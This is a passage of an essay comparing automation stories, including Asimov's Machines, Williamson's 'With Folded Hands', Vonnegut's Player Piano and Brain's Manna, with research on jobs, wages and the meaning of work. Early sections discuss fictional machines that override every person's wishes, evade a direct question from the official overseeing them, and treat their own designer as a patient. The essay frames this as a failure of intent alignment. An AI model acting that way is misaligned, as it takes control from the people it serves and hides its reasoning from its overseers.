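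The story partly supports her, since most people keep their livelihoods and much of their purpose. Workers laid off in one place find work elsewhere, and the Tropic Region is short of labour. The Northern vice-co-ordinator says that capable people are still in demand because somebody has to think of the right questions. He adds that cotton buyers keep their jobs because nobody can state what they test for when they feel a tuft, so nobody can give the Machine the criteria. This example is dated, since a machine-learning system can now learn to grade from examples without stated criteria. In Asimov's world, though, people lose almost nothing but power, and the loss does little visible damage. Byerley's remedy, a purge with a loyalty oath, would have been much harsher than anything the Machines have done to the Society.

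Calvin's comparison with climate and economic forces is weaker. Those forces often defeated people, but a drought does not respond to farmers digging a well by making them lose their land. Over centuries, people learned how droughts and slumps worked and got better at protecting themselves. The Machines learn how each opponent behaves and adjust their answers accordingly, and Calvin herself says that no one can stop them. Humanity may never have fully controlled its future, but it could at least try things that nobody had planned to defeat.

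Calvin's approval also depends on the Machines being right about what is good for people. If they are wrong, people have no way to find out, since those in charge are the least likely to notice. Ngoma calls his Region's Machine a labour-saving convenience that the Tropics could do without. If Calvin is right, Ngoma is mistaken, but he would see no sign of it in his daily work.

### Are these machines obedient?

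There is a good case for calling the humanoids obedient. They have one instruction and pursue nothing else, protecting themselves only so that they can keep carrying it out. Every step, from the free trial to the operating table, follows from the Prime Directive if even the slightest harm counts, and a more faithful humanoid would only apply the rule more thoroughly. On this reading, Sledge wrote a bad rule and the humanoids followed it. It is harder to call the Machines obedient, because the change from "a human being" to "humanity" is large, though Calvin thinks it follows from the job people gave them.

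The case against calling these machines aligned is that both sets defy every living person who objects. Underhill tells the humanoid what he wants, and it understands him but tells him that he has no choice. This is different from the honest mistake of Christiano's assistant, who buys the wrong fruit. The humanoids also defy the man who built them. Byerley, the highest official on Earth, asks the Machine a direct question and gets an evasive answer. Today's alignment researchers would count this as a failure of intent alignment, however kind the motive.

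A rule also has no wishes of its own, so somebody has to decide whether a sad novel counts as harm. In Williamson's story the humanoids decide, and nobody can overrule them. They obey their own reading of the rule, which is close to commanding themselves. Stoddard's comparison with government illustrates the problem. An official who enforces a law against a citizen's wishes is still obeying the law, but a court can correct the official's reading and a legislature can change the text. The humanoids answer to no court or legislature, and they treat the author of the Prime Directive as a patient.

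The two stories therefore fit the idea of obedient automation only if a rule can be the commander. If the commander must be a living person, they belong with the stories in which obedience would remove the harm. The humanoids would have stopped if they had done what Sledge wanted by the time he reached Two Rivers, whereas Steven Canis would still be out of a job if Manna did exactly what Burger-G wanted.

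Humanoids that obeyed living people, and left Aurora free to cook, drive and read, would still have put Underhill's agency out of business. His customers wanted humanoids, his salesman wanted to stop working, and the bank wanted a safer borrower. In Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), managers can change the machines' orders whenever they like but mostly see no reason to.

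## Player Piano (1952): machines that obey managers

Living people control the machines in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952). The managers and engineers who run American industry understand the equipment, hold the keys to the control boxes and can set a machine to make something else next week. Apart from a few worn-out lathes, the equipment does what they want, and nobody in the country goes hungry. But most people know they have nothing to do that anyone needs.

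### A milling machine in Schenectady

Kurt Vonnegut worked in public relations for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, from 1947 to 1950. Standish, who interviewed him for *Playboy* in 1973, describes *Player Piano* as a reaction to company scientists who cheerfully planned to mechanize everything and take care of everybody. In the interview, Vonnegut traced the book to a computer-operated milling machine, which the company built because it was very expensive to have machinists cut the complicated curves of jet-engine rotors. The engineers expected little boxes and punched cards to run all sorts of other machines before long. Vonnegut thought the idea made perfect sense and saw nothing vicious in it, but he was sorry for the people who "got their dignity from their jobs". He told another interviewer, Cargas, that critics called him a science fiction writer only because they had never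 seen Schenectady.

Engineers in the 1940s had several ways to make a machine tool run by itself, and the choice between two of them matters for the novel. With record-playback, a skilled machinist makes the first part by hand while the equipment records the tool's movements on tape. The machine repeats those movements when the tape is played, and copies of the tape can run any number of machines. With numerical control, nobody makes a first part by hand. A programmer in an office works from the drawing and writes the tool's path as numbers on a tape that the machine follows. Both methods remove the machinist from routine production, but only record-playback still requires a skilled machinist for each new part.

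By 1947, General Electric had a working record-playback system, accurate to about a thousandth of an inch. Harry Palmer, a manager at the company, hoped it would multiply the output of the few best machinists. General Electric and other companies dropped it in favour of numerical control. The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) argues that the rejected methods were equally promising, and that firms and the Air Force turned them down because they left control of production with skilled workers. In 1946, General Electric had been through the largest strike in its history, over the replacement of machinists by less skilled workers. According to lecture notes on Noble's earlier article *Social Choice in Machine Design*, managers saw recording as defective because a machinist still had to do it. The military spent $62 million developing numerical control, but the technology was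 too expensive for small firms and performed poorly for years.

This account has critics. Numerical control could cut shapes that no machinist could cut with manual controls, and an EBSCO reference article attributes its success both to its ability to automate general-purpose machine tools and to the greater control it gave managers. Noble grants that record-playback had technical shortcomings at first. In an exchange of letters with James Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, objected that Noble had studied aerospace bureaucracies with fewer than 10% of the installed machines. In small job shops, he wrote, the same technology made the work more skilled. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, called the history masterful but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably "deskills" workers. Norway's experience supports his view,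 because laws there required firms to consult workers when they introduced the machines, and operators at one state-owned weapons factory edited the programs themselves. The record is good evidence that managers cared who held the knowledge, but weaker evidence that this concern determined their choice of numerical control.

Vonnegut's factory uses record-playback, a method real firms gave up. His engineers record their best machinist once, then lay off the others, which works as long as the factory keeps making the same parts. He doesn't explain who would record a new part when nobody in town has run a lathe for ten years.

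### The town on two sides of a river

The novel's social order begins during a war, when managers and engineers learn to run the factories with almost no workers while American men and women are away fighting. The soldiers come home to find their jobs gone, and some riot and smash machines. The government jails thousands under new antisabotage laws.

Ten years later, the town of Ilium, New York, has three parts. Managers, engineers and civil servants live in the northwest, the machines occupy the northeast, and almost everybody else lives across the Iroquois River in Homestead. Blowing up the bridge between the two sides would change few people's daily routines. Paul Proteus, the thirty-five-year-old manager of the Ilium Works, takes off his tie and puts on a leather jacket before he drives across to Homestead.

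Halyard, a State Department official, explains the system to a foreign visitor, the Shah of Bratpuhr. The government taxes the machines as well as personal incomes, and uses the money to employ everyone who cannot support himself by doing some job better than a machine. These people choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, which mends roads and drains. The corpsmen call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. Industry remains in private hands, but a committee of its leaders coordinates it to prevent the waste of competition. Halyard says that the average man's standard of living has risen immensely, and nothing in the story contradicts him.

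EPICAC XIV, a computer that fills thirty-one chambers of Carlsbad Caverns, calculates how many refrigerators, door knobs and pinochle decks the country and its customers can have, and at what price. It also calculates how many engineers and managers this will take, which test scores separate useful people from useless ones, and how many soldiers and corpsmen the government can support at what pay.

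The scores follow people for life. Anyone can look up anyone else's IQ at the Ilium police station, and a job at the Works requires a graduate degree. A man in a Homestead saloon tells Paul that six hundred young people have just competed for twenty-seven college places, and that his son, who is wonderful with machines, didn't get one. Paul suggests a repair shop. The man answers that he planned to open one when he was laid off, and so did Joe, Sam and Alf, so Ilium would have one repairman for every broken article. His reasoning is sound, because when thousands of people lose the same kind of job at once, they crowd into the few trades left, and everyone's chances of finding good work elsewhere get worse.

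The next day the man says that his son has hanged himself, then admits that he has no son. He is James Lasher, a minister with a degree in anthropology, and he wanted to see how a manager would react.

People in Homestead still have the legal right to speak, worship and vote, and Halyard is proud of this. But the President they elected is a handsome television actor who reads a speech somebody else wrote and stumbles over the word "chaos". Listening to him, Halyard realises that politics and government now exist side by side with almost no contact. Private First Class Hacketts, who has twenty-three years of his enlistment left, drills with a wooden rifle because the authorities, made cautious by the riots, give soldiers real ones only overseas.

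From his limousine, the Shah sees people working on the roads and asks who owns these slaves, or *Takaru* in his language. Halyard tells him that they are citizens. The Shah is delighted to learn the English word and goes on treating the two words as the same. When he sees the Army on parade, he asks how anyone gets these men to do what they do if they are not slaves, and a general answers, "Patriotism". The joke is a little unfair to Halyard, since the corpsmen are well fed and nobody owns them. But they are weaker than slaves in one respect, because a slave owner depends on his slaves' work, while the managers of Ilium would hardly notice if the Reeks and Wrecks went on strike.

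### A recording, an invention and a kitchen

Thirteen years before the story opens, Paul and two other young engineers asked a foreman at the Works for his best machinist. The foreman chose Rudy Hertz. They connected their recorder to his lathe, taped him making a shaft for a small motor, and took him across the street for a beer. Rudy didn't quite understand the equipment, but he was proud that they had picked him out of thousands. A loop of that tape now controls fifty lathes.

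Rudy himself hardly suffered, since he was close to retirement. When Paul runs into him in Homestead, he is a cheerful, deaf pensioner who tells the whole saloon that Doctor Proteus once praised his hands. He puts a nickel in the player piano in Paul's honour and points out the keys moving with nobody playing. The other machinists, who lost their jobs to the recording, stand around the bar in silence. Machinists could once stop the factory by refusing to work, but managers with a good tape no longer needed anyone's consent. During the riots, the managers kept the master tapes in steel boxes bolted to the floor.

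On the other side of the river, Bud Calhoun manages the Ilium petroleum terminal, where he has long idle stretches and can't stop inventing things. He builds a gadget that runs the terminal better than he did, and the personnel machines then eliminate his job classification, which puts seventy-two people out of work across the country. Bud gets $500 from the suggestion system, the biggest award of the year. Paul thinks Bud should be designing machines, but the tests found that he has no aptitude for design, and three letters to his university bring back the same graph. Before their conversation ends, Bud begins sketching a box with buttons to replace Paul's secretary, to whom Bud is more or less engaged, though Paul remarks that a memo on the guardhouse wall would do as well.

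Nobody ordered Bud to automate his post. Vonnegut makes this believable by giving him an ordinary motive, the pleasure of getting a machine to work. Late in the novel, Paul and his friend Ed Finnerty sit among the wrecked machines and agree that they were never happier than when they were getting the lathes to run from Rudy's tape.

The Hagstrohms of Chicago show the same loss in housework. Halyard takes the Shah to meet them because Edgar Hagstrohm, a corpsman, is statistically the average American. Their prefabricated house has appliances that clean, cook and wash in moments. When the Shah asks what Edgar's wife, Wanda, is in such a hurry to get to, the answer is mostly television. The washing machine is broken, but Wanda doesn't mind doing the laundry in the tub because it gives her something to do. When Edgar confesses to an affair, she blames herself, since the house is so easy to run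 that nobody needs her. Edgar later cuts up the house with a blowtorch.

### The revolt and the Orange-O machine

Lasher, Finnerty and a professor named von Neumann organise a rebellion, the Ghost Shirt Society, and make Paul its figurehead. They take the name from the Ghost Dance movement of the 1890s, in which some Native Americans wore shirts they believed would stop bullets. In Ilium, the rebels plan to seize the police station, the Works and the communications centres, decide calmly which machines to keep, and then replace automatic controls with people, one machine at a time.

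The rebel leaders' followers, many of them drunk, blow up the sewage plant, knock down a radio tower and set out to wreck the bakery. One man with a shotgun destroys only traffic safety boxes. The rising fails in most cities, and the men sent to destroy the computer EPICAC botch the attack by carrying nitroglycerine in Coke bottles. By morning the authorities are announcing from a helicopter that they will blockade Ilium for six months unless the people hand over their leaders.

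The leaders see the wreckage as a chance to show how happily people can live with almost no machines. At the railway station, they find a crowd around a vending machine for Orange-O, a drink that almost nobody in America could stomach before the revolt. Bud Calhoun and a tall millwright, who earlier fixed Paul's fuel pump with the sweatband of his hat, are repairing it. The crowd applauds, queues for Orange-O, and moves on to help repair the ticket machine. Outside, a teenager is looking for a small motor to build a gadget that plays the drums.

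Paul sees people eager to recreate the old nightmare, and he gives himself up with the other three. His reading is harsh, because the men at the station are enjoying what the order took from them, a difficult job and an audience that wants it done. They would presumably enjoy mending a plough just as much. The trouble comes later, when the repairs are finished and the whole town needs only one millwright. Paul has better reason to worry about the drum gadget, since some drummer will lose by it and the boy hasn't thought about drummers.

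### Who gives the orders?

Paul has the highest income in Ilium but very little authority. Headquarters uses EPICAC's figures to decide how many refrigerator backs his machines will stamp. He has begged for years for permission to scrap Rudy's old lathes. When Bud asks for a job, Paul can't give him one because the plan allots the Works one lubrication engineer and the personnel machines would reject a second. The people who work across the river are subject to the same tests that shut out the people of Homestead. Halyard discovers that he never completed a physical education requirement at college, which voids his doctorate, and he loses his career when he fails the make-up test.

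People still run America in *Player Piano*, though the Shah half suspects that EPICAC does. He kneels and asks the computer an ancient riddle, and when it only hums he dismisses it as a false god. People supply EPICAC's facts and chose efficient production as its goal. They also make the most important appointments themselves. Kroner, who heads the Eastern Division, chooses the next manager of the Pittsburgh Works with one colleague, over dinners and conversations about his shotguns. Without instruction from any machine, he is willing to overlook Paul's police record if Paul will testify against Finnerty and Lasher. Orders come from an organisation made up of a few senior men, a planning committee and a thick manual of policy, and its managers obey it as closely as their equipment does.

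On this evidence, the novel is a clearer case of obedient automation than "With Folded Hands". Unlike the humanoids in that story, Ilium's lathes and personnel machines do what their living commanders want, and making them more obedient would help nobody in Homestead.

The managers carry on replacing people with machines even though their committee has abolished competition. Competition therefore can't explain their behaviour, as it does in the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that rivals force one another to replace people. Lasher explains that public relations men once invented a story about heroic managers to make big business popular, and that the managers' successors now believe it. Kroner tells Paul that there is no higher calling than opening doors for civilisation. Paul has his doubts, but he finds the whole botch so logical that he can't see how history could have gone differently.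 When he imagines uniting the two banks of the river, he realises that he wouldn't know what to do next.

### What happened to the jobs

The America Vonnegut imagined, where machines had replaced most workers, did not come about. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers outside farming had about 49 million employees in 1952 and about 159 million in 2025. Manufacturing, the industry Vonnegut was watching, grew from roughly 15 million jobs to more than 19 million in 1979 before a long decline to under 13 million. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen found that only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

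Part of the explanation is that Vonnegut combined his machines with a closed economy. EPICAC fixes the number of refrigerators and the number of people who may make them, so cheaper production creates no work anywhere else. Bud Calhoun can design a talking car and a mouse alarm, but no firm is free to hire him for it. In the real United States, people bought more of the goods that became cheaper and spent the rest of their money on other things, and new employers hired people to supply them, which kept most people in work.

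About 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in the early 1950s, compared with about 89% in 2025, though poor health and other causes account for some of that fall. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Some towns have come to resemble Homestead, where the novel's displaced workers live, even while the national figures looked healthy.

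Paul credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the point that machines devalued first muscle work and then routine mental work, and his secretary wonders whether "the real brainwork" will be next. The evidence from generative AI is recent and mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, and barely appeared where they use it to help with tasks.

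Other researchers have looked for an effect and found none. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1% two years after chatbots became common. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing unusually fast. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some sign that firms were hiring fewer young people into those jobs.

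These results are less contradictory than they look. If firms stop recruiting beginners but keep their existing staff, a study of people who already have jobs, like the Danish one, would largely miss the change, and national totals would barely move. The American payroll study is the one designed to catch such a change, but its results are also the most open to other explanations, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose sharply. Controls for each firm's overall fortunes only partly address this, because a firm in trouble may cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. If the effect is real, the people affected are more like Lasher's invented son, a capable eighteen-year-old for whom there is no opening, than like the machinists at the bar.

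We cannot learn much from the record since 1952 about what happens if machines can also do the new jobs that growth creates, because the machines of that period could not do them.

### Whether people need to be needed

The novel's second claim comes from Lasher, who says that Americans learned for generations to measure themselves by their usefulness in the market, and then the engineers took the market away. He used to tell his congregation that their part in the economy was nothing compared with the life of the spirit. Now that they have lost that part, he says, they are finding that what remains is "just about zero".

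The classic study of how unemployment affects people, *Marienthal* (1933), predates the novel. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel lived in and observed an Austrian village of 478 families whose textile factory had closed. They expected that people might use their free time to read more or take up politics, but loans from the workers' library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men wandered along the main street and could not say how they had spent their mornings. The researchers classed 69% of families as resigned, 23% as unbroken and 8% as broken by despair or apathy.

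Lasher would recognise the village, but its people had lost their wages as well as their work, and the researchers found that families' mood varied with their income. Families they called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while apathetic families had 19. People in Homestead are well fed and warmly clothed, so a test of their case has to separate the effect of losing pay from the effect of losing work.

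*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, reports an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh. The researchers divided 745 Rohingya refugees, who are largely barred from working, into three groups. One was paid weekly for simple work, another received the same money without working, and the third was a comparison group. The people with work had considerably better psychological health afterwards than those who received only the money, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. This is close to Vonnegut's claim, and the evidence is about as clear as any on the subject. However, the refugees had very little else to fill their days and the work lasted only weeks, so the result may not apply to a rich country with lodges, sports and gardens.

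Cash studies in rich countries give less clear evidence. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week, and recipients spent most of that time on leisure. Their mental health improved at first, but the improvement had faded by the second year. In Finland, the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. Recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 for other unemployed people, though fewer than a third of those surveyed responded. Neither experiment shows what would happen if nobody's work were needed, because the participants could still look for jobs and their neighbours had jobs.

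Other people's disapproval may hurt the unemployed as much as the lack of work itself. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed Germans into retirement and found that they became more satisfied with life, though their days were much the same. A retired person has a respectable reason for not working. Rudy Hertz, the one contented man in the saloon, is a pensioner. If this is right, a society that no longer needed most people's labour could in time stop despising those who don't work, and Paul's wife, Anita, would lose this reason for looking down on Homestead. Paul wishes it were a hundred years later, with everybody used to the change.

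From 2020 the public employment service offered a guaranteed job to the long-term unemployed of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues did their study. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, reported that participants gained income, social standing, daily structure and a feeling of collective purpose. The program had only 62 participants, and each could choose work that suited them. In Vonnegut's novel, forty men from the Reeks and Wrecks stand around a single pothole. Even so, the man who patches it waves Paul's car around the fresh tar with great importance, and his workmates watch to make sure that Paul obeys. Public works failed in Ilium because the men had too little to do, although the government had enough money to find them more.

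### Women, lost factories and the missing plan

The novel treats usefulness as almost entirely a male concern. Katharine Finch is the only woman at the Ilium Works, and Vonnegut calls her more a symbol of rank than a real help. Without her husband, whom she married after falsely claiming to be pregnant, Anita would be living in Homestead instead of on the north side. Lasher worries about what men's sons will have to live for. Machines also took women's jobs in the offices and on the cable-braiding line, but Vonnegut never has a woman in Homestead complain about it. Wanda Hagstrohm comes closest, but she misses doing the laundry, not a job.

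This was a poor guide to what came next. About 35% of American women were working or looking for work in 1952, and about 57% were in 2025, which is a large part of why employment grew so much. Twenty years before the novel, the Marienthal researchers had noticed that work and purpose might mean different things to men and women. They described the village women as unpaid rather than unemployed, since they still had households to run on less money, yet many wanted to go back to the factory.

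The charge that Vonnegut is nostalgic for factory work is only half fair. Paul keeps a photograph of the original workshop, in which everyone down to the sweepers looks fiercely proud, and he goes to the old part of Building 58 when he is depressed. But Vonnegut also mentions women who sat staring at their machines long after their shifts had ended, and Anita points out that the men of Homestead used to swear at their jobs and strike every year. Lasher concedes much of this. He thinks the sense of taking part had been draining away since before the war, when half the workers no longer understood the machines they ran or the things they made. He is therefore partly complaining about the same factories whose loss he mourns, and Vonnegut never settles whether people want their old jobs back or something those jobs had already stopped giving them.

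Vonnegut also finds humor in this longing. Paul stands in his kitchen imagining himself as a frontiersman bringing home a bear, until the washing machine interrupts him. He buys an old farm without electricity and takes Anita there, hoping to begin again. She loves it and starts planning where to put its antiques in their own house.

Vonnegut never makes clear what should replace the managers' order. Before the revolt, the Society plans to put people back in place of the controls, without asking who would want to spend eight hours doing what a tape can do. Afterwards its leaders propose a life of wood fires, walking and books, but they hold to this only until they reach the railway station. Vonnegut hardly considers milder alternatives, such as shorter hours shared among more people, a say for Homestead in what the Works makes, or a large enough tax on machines to let people start things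 of their own. Lasher never expected to win and wanted only to have tried, "for the record". Paul begins a toast to a better world, thinks of the people mending the Orange-O machine, and drinks to the record instead. Half a century later, by contrast, Marshall Brain spent much of the second half of *Manna* describing the society he would put in the old one's place.

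## Manna (2003): machines that obey owners

Brain subtitled his novella "Two Views of Humanity's Future". In the first view, set in the United States, company owners command the machines, and most people end up in windowless welfare housing. In the second, set in Australia, the residents own the machines in equal shares. Jacob Lewis narrates both. When the story starts, he is fifteen and works part-time in a burger restaurant.

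### A voice in the headset

The restaurant is the Burger-G in Cary, North Carolina. Some of the chain's branches are clean and quick while others are chaotic, and one bad visit can put a customer off the whole chain. So Burger-G commissions software to direct staff the same way at every branch. The software, Manna 1.0, runs on a PC in a back corner. It takes data from the cash registers, the time clock and buttons that customers press when they see a problem, and uses the number of customers to predict when the bins will fill up.

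The software gives each employee one step at a time. When Jane has to clean the restroom, the voice in her headset tells her to put the warning cone outside the door. She does so and says "OK". It tells her to block the door open, and they continue this way through the bucket and the mop. The software may then tell a colleague to check the toilets and the mirror.

Jacob finds the job easier under this first version, because the voice never shouts and he can have music in the background. The female employees like that it doesn't hit on them. But for a few minutes after he takes the headset off, he feels disoriented and has to turn his brain back on to get out of the building. His father, an airline pilot, comes in for lunch and is appalled. "Good Lord, you are nothing but a piece of a robot," he says. He complains that it's all so Joe Garcia, the founder of Burger-G, can make $20 million a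 year, though Jacob thinks Garcia makes more.

After three months of trials, the staff get nearly twice as much done. Burger-G installs the software nationwide and dismisses more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves nearly $100 million a year. Better staffing and higher productivity save another $150 million. The managers are the first to lose their jobs, whereas most of Vonnegut's managers keep theirs. Other chains then buy similar software because, Brain writes, "They had to do it in order to compete," an explanation that would not fit Vonnegut's planned economy.

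### Firing, bidding and timing

Manna draws up the staff schedules from the start. Version 2.0 connects it to telephones and email, so it can remind people of their shifts and call in replacements. Version 3.0 can fire people, and it fires Steven Canis. As word gets around, workers who are about to be late once too often start calling in to quit before it can fire them.

Version 4.0 can hire other companies. When a car park needs new lines, the restaurant's Manna requests bids from local maintenance firms, checks their references with hundreds of other Manna systems, chooses one and pays a deposit, all in less than ten seconds. This is ordinary purchasing done quickly, but systems that can share records of how well a painter did a job can also share records of whether a cashier came in on time. The blacklist in the story can arise without a plot against workers, because each employer wants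 to avoid a bad hire.

The same version times every task. If Jane takes 4 minutes 10 seconds on a job that takes 3 minutes 30 seconds on average across the industry, the voice tells her and asks her to focus. Manna fires anyone who is consistently slow. Brain compares this to speeding up an assembly line, but the effect could be harsher than he says. If firms dismiss the slowest workers and recalculate the average from those who remain, the average time falls and a new group of workers counts as slow.

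Jacob's friend Brian works in a huge discount store with about fifty people on a shift. He walks six or eight miles a day, straightening shelves and looking for spills, and never sees a colleague, because Manna routes everyone separately and staggers their breaks. Brian guesses this is to stop them wasting time talking. It also means they can't compare their pay or plan a walkout. The narrator never mentions a union.

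Manna then moves into skilled work by dividing it up. Hospitals have one surgeon open the chest, a second do the grafts and a third inspect the result. This lets them train cheaper technicians to open and close the chest. By then Manna manages about half the workers in the United States.

### Why pay falls to the minimum

Everybody who wears a headset earns the minimum wage, though Manna has made them far more productive. Brain's explanation is that the worker's choice is "minimum wage or zero". A simple bargaining formula from labour economics shows what this argument needs in order to work. Hourly pay, w, is

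w = the larger of m and b + β(y − b)

Here m is the legal minimum wage, y is what an hour of the worker's labour is worth to the firm, and b is the worker's outside option, all in dollars an hour. The two sides together gain y − b by keeping the worker in the job, and β is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that the worker can bargain for.

The table is an illustration with invented figures and a minimum wage of $8.

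| Situation | y | b | β | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Manna | $20 | $10 | 0.5 | $15 |
| Manna doubles output | $40 | $10 | 0.5 | $25 |
| Firms also share a blacklist | $40 | $0 | 0.5 | $20 |
| Firms also make take-it-or-leave-it offers | $40 | $0 | 0 | $8, the legal minimum |

In the illustration, doubling output raises pay by $10 if nothing else changes, which is roughly why economists expect productive workers to earn more. Brain's conclusion therefore holds only if Manna weakens workers' bargaining position by more than it raises their output. The blacklist alone doesn't weaken it enough, because pay is still $20, more than before Manna arrived. Pay drops to the minimum only when workers can no longer bargain at all.

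Brain gives a good reason why they might lose that ability. A manager who had spent weeks training Jane would have paid something to keep her. When a voice tells each worker what to do next, a stranger can do Jane's job on the first morning, so Manna could replace her with what Brain calls "another warm body" at almost no loss to the firm.

The blacklist explains why a worker walks faster and comes in at ten minutes' notice, which is not the effect Brain emphasises. The loss of bargaining power explains her low pay. The blacklist ruins people whom Manna has fired, but a reliable worker who resigns can still get a minimum-wage job at another firm that uses Manna. Her outside option is therefore about $8, and if she could still bargain for half the gain, she would earn $24.

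The argument has a gap. A firm that pays $8 for labour worth $40 makes a large profit on every hour, so a rival could offer $9 and take the best staff, and another could offer $10. Brain answers that there are plenty of unemployed people, including former managers, office workers whose jobs have gone overseas and cashiers replaced by automated checkouts. This answer works only while jobs are scarce.

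Evidence from real labour markets supports both Brain and his critics. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated that employers who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the labour offered to them, even though workers there can change employers with a click, which ought to make pay competitive. Employers can evidently hold pay down without a blacklist.

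In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) found that pay in the United States rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff. Young workers without a college education were especially likely to move to better-paying jobs. They had better alternatives even though scheduling and monitoring software was common by then. This suggests that Brain underrated the importance of the state of the labour market, which can matter more to low-paid workers than the software their employers use.

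### How lost jobs become lost power

In Brain's story, the last obstacle to replacing the workers altogether is that software can't see. Then a chip company starts selling a vision module for $8,000, and within a year hundreds of manufacturers are showing robots that clean, cook, lay bricks and drive trucks. Burger-G opens a restaurant with no human staff at its original site in Cary, where Manna instructs robots instead. About half of American workers have the kind of low-paid service jobs that the robots can do.

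Jacob keeps working longer than most people, first as a teacher and then as a school administrator. Manna dismisses him on a Friday afternoon. The network has data showing that he can't pay his rent, that nobody will hire him, that almost everything he has is leased and that no friend has offered to take him in. Two robots walk him out of the building, ask him three questions about his means and put him on a bus. He loses his income, his home and his freedom of movement that afternoon because each depended on the one before.

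The bus takes Jacob to a windowless brown cube, 417 feet along each side, built of terrafoam, a cheap foamed clay. Each resident has a 5-by-10-foot room with a bed and a television. The building was designed for 76,800 people, and the government is adding bunk beds to double that number. Robots cook acceptable food and serve it in fifteen-minute shifts. Jacob may walk outside whenever he likes, but if he goes too far, robots politely give him a reason to turn back, such as blasting, a flash flood or a rabid dog. If he ignores them, they inject him and he wakes up in his room. He may leave for good if he finds an income, but only Manna could give him one.

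People in terrafoam have lost every means of changing the rules they live under:

- They can't strike, because nobody needs their labour.
- They can't riot. Cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, the police jail anyone who talks about a protest, and the security forces are robots.
- They can vote, but only candidates whom the rich support ever get on the ballot.
- They can't leave, because of the robots at the edge.

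Automation directly takes away people's ability to strike. It only partly explains why they can no longer riot, because Brain attributes the surveillance to laws passed after terrorist attacks, which a country could pass without any robots. The robot guards still matter, since human police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that depends on them has to keep them on its side.

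Brain doesn't describe how the rich came to control the vote, and the timing makes their control harder to believe. While the robots are replacing half the workforce, the people losing their jobs are the largest group of voters. They could elect a government that taxed the robots, as the government in *Player Piano* does. Jacob remarks that for some reason no one seemed to have thought about the effects, which is a weak explanation for a change that threatens half the population. Kulveit and colleagues later offered a fuller explanation, that governments have less reason to heed people whose work and taxes they no longer need.

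Jacob's roommate, Burt, explains why nobody helps them now. When Jacob's family had a swimming pool, he says, billions of people were living on a dollar or two a day, and the family did nothing. By this reasoning, the rich behind their city walls are no crueller than Jacob's family was. Jacob replies that one swimming pool would not have changed anything in Africa, which is roughly what a rich person in the story might say about terrafoam. Burt's argument explains why the rich are indifferent, but not why voters gave up so much before they were poor.

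### Equal shares and referees

Two women get Jacob out. His father had bought two shares in a company called 4GC, and each share entitles one person to live in the Australia Project. Jacob gives the second share to Burt.

An American programmer named Eric Renson founded the company after he tried to fight the spread of Manna at home and gave up. He sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and used the trillion dollars to buy mines, automated factories and land, including 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback. Australia's citizens later joined. The robots make everything, and each resident gets 1,000 credits a week whether or not they work. The credits ration materials and energy. An outfit costs 6 credits, housing usually costs 100 to 500 a week, and many people don't spend their whole allowance.

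This restores people's livelihood completely and offers an answer to Vonnegut's worry about purpose. Brain compares Australia to a cruise that everyone has already paid for, where some people lie by the pool and others write, invent or raise children. Clothes designers submit their work to a catalogue, and robots will make three copies of a design or three million. Millions of people pledged credits for a trip to an orbiting hotel, and engineers who liked the idea designed the lifts to it. Jacob chooses a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he grows food, makes clay pots and is happy. Paul Proteus, the hero of *Player Piano*, wanted much the same from his farm. Brain assumes that most people have a talent they would develop if they had the time. He may be right, but in the Austrian village of Marienthal, people borrowed fewer library books after the factory closed, even though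 they had more free time.

The residents' power is harder to judge. Linda, one of the women who recruited Jacob, tells him about Vertebrane, a computer that replaces three of his neck bones and connects to the nerves between his brain and his body. It brings him music, telephone calls and directions, and can exercise his body while he watches a film. It also records everything he senses and does, and robots called referees monitor this record live. Linda explains that if a man runs at somebody with a raised bat, a referee "just disconnects your brain from your muscles" and takes over his body, and the authorities detain and retrain him. Shouting obscenities in public is also against the rules.

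Linda insists that this is nothing like Manna, which she compares to slavery, because "you are always in control of Vertebrane". She is in control when she chooses music, but the man with the bat plainly is not, and most readers will be glad of that. The important question is who decides what counts as a violation. "We make them," Linda says of the rules. "Everyone is involved."

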